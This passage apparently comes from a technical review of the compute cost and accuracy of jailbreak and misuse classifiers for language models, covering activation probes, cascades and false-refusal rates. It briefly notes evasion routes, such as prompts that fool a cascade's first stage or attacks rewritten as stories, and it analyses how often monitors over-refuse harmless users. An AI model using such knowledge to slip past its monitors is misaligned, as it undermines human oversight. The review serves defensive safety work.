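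Each new target model requires new labels. Pacchiardi and colleagues' method, which tests a new model only on a small reference set, would reduce this labeling if it works for jailbreaks. With 100 reference prompts and eight responses each, the team would need 800 new responses instead of 80,000, but it would also need full results from earlier models.

A ranking misses some kinds of failure more than others. The success probes of Kirch and colleagues often failed on unfamiliar attack methods, and if a ranking puts a new kind of attack near the bottom, the team won't see it. The team can guard against this by also running some low-ranked prompts. In the example with 100,000 candidates, running 1,000 random prompts from the 72,000 that the team skipped would require 8,000 more responses and should reveal seven or eight failures. Finding 20 would suggest that the ranking misses far more failures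 than the team assumed.

### Reusing the target's activations

Cunningham and colleagues tested how well a classifier can detect requests for help with biological weapons if it reuses the target model's computation. For comparison, they also tested separate classifiers of several sizes. They trained all the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and each classifier read only the prompt. The table shows how much computation each method uses as a share of the target model's.

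| Method | Cost | Cost of separate classifiers with similar detection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Under 0.6% (worse than the smallest one tested) |
| Linear probe that takes the highest running average of token scores | 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Copy of the target's last layer, retrained as a classifier | 4.25% | About 25% |

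Anthropic keeps the target's design confidential, so the 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative figures, not measurements. Still, one layer of a large model almost certainly takes much less compute than a separate model a quarter of that model's size. The retrained layer may delay the answer, though, because it uses an added question that the target has to process.

"Similar detection" here means a similar log-space AUROC. This is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate, with the false positive rate limited to 0.1% to 10% and plotted on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. An ordinary AUROC gives most of its weight to false positive rates that no operator would accept.

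The test prompts included 2,500 that people had written to get past other classifiers, but nobody had tried to fool the ones being tested. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be weaker than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is targeting.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on every request and a costlier one only on the requests that the cheap one can't settle. If the two cost C₁ and C₂ per request and the cheap one forwards a share f, the expected cost is

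C₁ + f·C₂.

If the first stage uses 0.1% as much compute per request as the second and forwards 5% of requests, the cascade uses 5.1% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. If the first stage uses 4.25% as much, the total rises to 9.25%.

Cunningham and colleagues tried this with a second stage as large as the target model. With either the running-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone, with no significant loss in log-space AUROC. At some settings it did slightly better than the large classifier. Because the two stages make different mistakes, the first let through many harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged, but few harmful ones that the second would have caught. However, an attacker can exploit this design, because a prompt that fools the first stage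 never reaches the second.

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks by reading only the prompt. A probe scores each prompt, and the cascade admits those below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given written instructions for spotting such requests.

To choose the two thresholds, they start with a policy that sends every prompt to Flash. They then move prompts to the probe, starting from the lowest and highest scores, where the probe is most confident. At each step they take prompts from whichever end adds less error per Flash call avoided. Moving prompts to the probe can also reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

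The resulting cascade did about as well as Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Its measured error was lower, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The share of prompts it sent to Flash at its best setting is unclear, because the paper gives both 8% and 3%. Either share would cost more than a fiftieth if all prompts were equally long, so the forwarded prompts were probably shorter than average. This is plausible because some of the harmless test prompts had more than 900,000 tokens.

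Training on long prompts is also expensive. An ordinary attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in long ones. Adding long prompts to its training reduced this to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 3% without training on any long prompts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested four systems that check both prompts and responses. The table gives each system's computation relative to the first system's. A serious jailbreak is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

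| System | Computation | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the response together with the prompt | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

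The paper's headline 40-fold saving is for the last system relative to the second. The two systems were not equally accurate, because the last refused about a third more traffic. The last system may also be harder to jailbreak, but one successful jailbreak against it and two against the second are too few to tell.

Part of the saving came from newer classifiers and more efficient software. An updated second stage used about a third as much compute as the earlier version, even without a cascade. Cascading two classifiers then roughly halved the compute. It couldn't save more because the first stage ran on all traffic and used a third as much compute as the second. With 10% of traffic forwarded, the total was 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The probe uses almost no compute and forwards 5.5%, which reduces the total to about 0.055, an eighth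 as much.

For forwarded exchanges, the final system averages the probe's and the classifier's scores with nearly equal weights, and it refuses fewer than 1 in 100. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms, since most of them lead only to a second check.

### Wrongly refused users

A harmless user who is turned away costs the operator something too. If e is the share of all requests that the filter wrongly refuses and R is the cost of one wrong refusal, the expected cost per request becomes

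C = F + (1 − b)G + eR.

Suppose an answer costs one cent to generate and a wrong refusal costs the operator a dollar in complaints and lost business. The 8-billion-parameter guard costs 0.033 cents per request to run. If 0.05% of requests are wrongly refused, those refusals add an average of 0.05 cents per request. At 1%, the false positive rate at which Karne compared guards, they add one cent per request, which is as much as generating the answer and about 30 times as much as running the guard.

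*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's first published system of this kind increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 requests per million. The newest system refused 500 per million. Some of these refusals were correct, so the figures are upper limits on how many harmless requests each system refused.

An average refusal rate can also hide differences between groups of users. When the Anthropic researchers set their probe and their separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Switching to the probe alone would therefore affect biologists and chemists more than other users.

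Kramár and colleagues account for false alarms when they set thresholds. In their error measure, one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks. False alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions count less than missed attacks.

These weights apply to rates, so their effect on users depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a 1% false positive rate wrongly refuses about 10 harmless requests per 1,000, while a 10% miss rate lets through an average of 0.1 attacks. Treating these two rates as equally bad means accepting about 100 wrong refusals to stop one attack.

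Whether the probe or the language model looks better also depends on the error weights. Kramár and colleagues claim in one place that their selected probe beats language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but with their final weights its error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. In an earlier version, which gave missed attacks a fifth of their final weight, the same kind of probe had an error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%. With the final thresholds, the probe missed 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten as stories and Flash missed 21%, but on known jailbreaks the probe missed 2.4% and Flash 8.7%.
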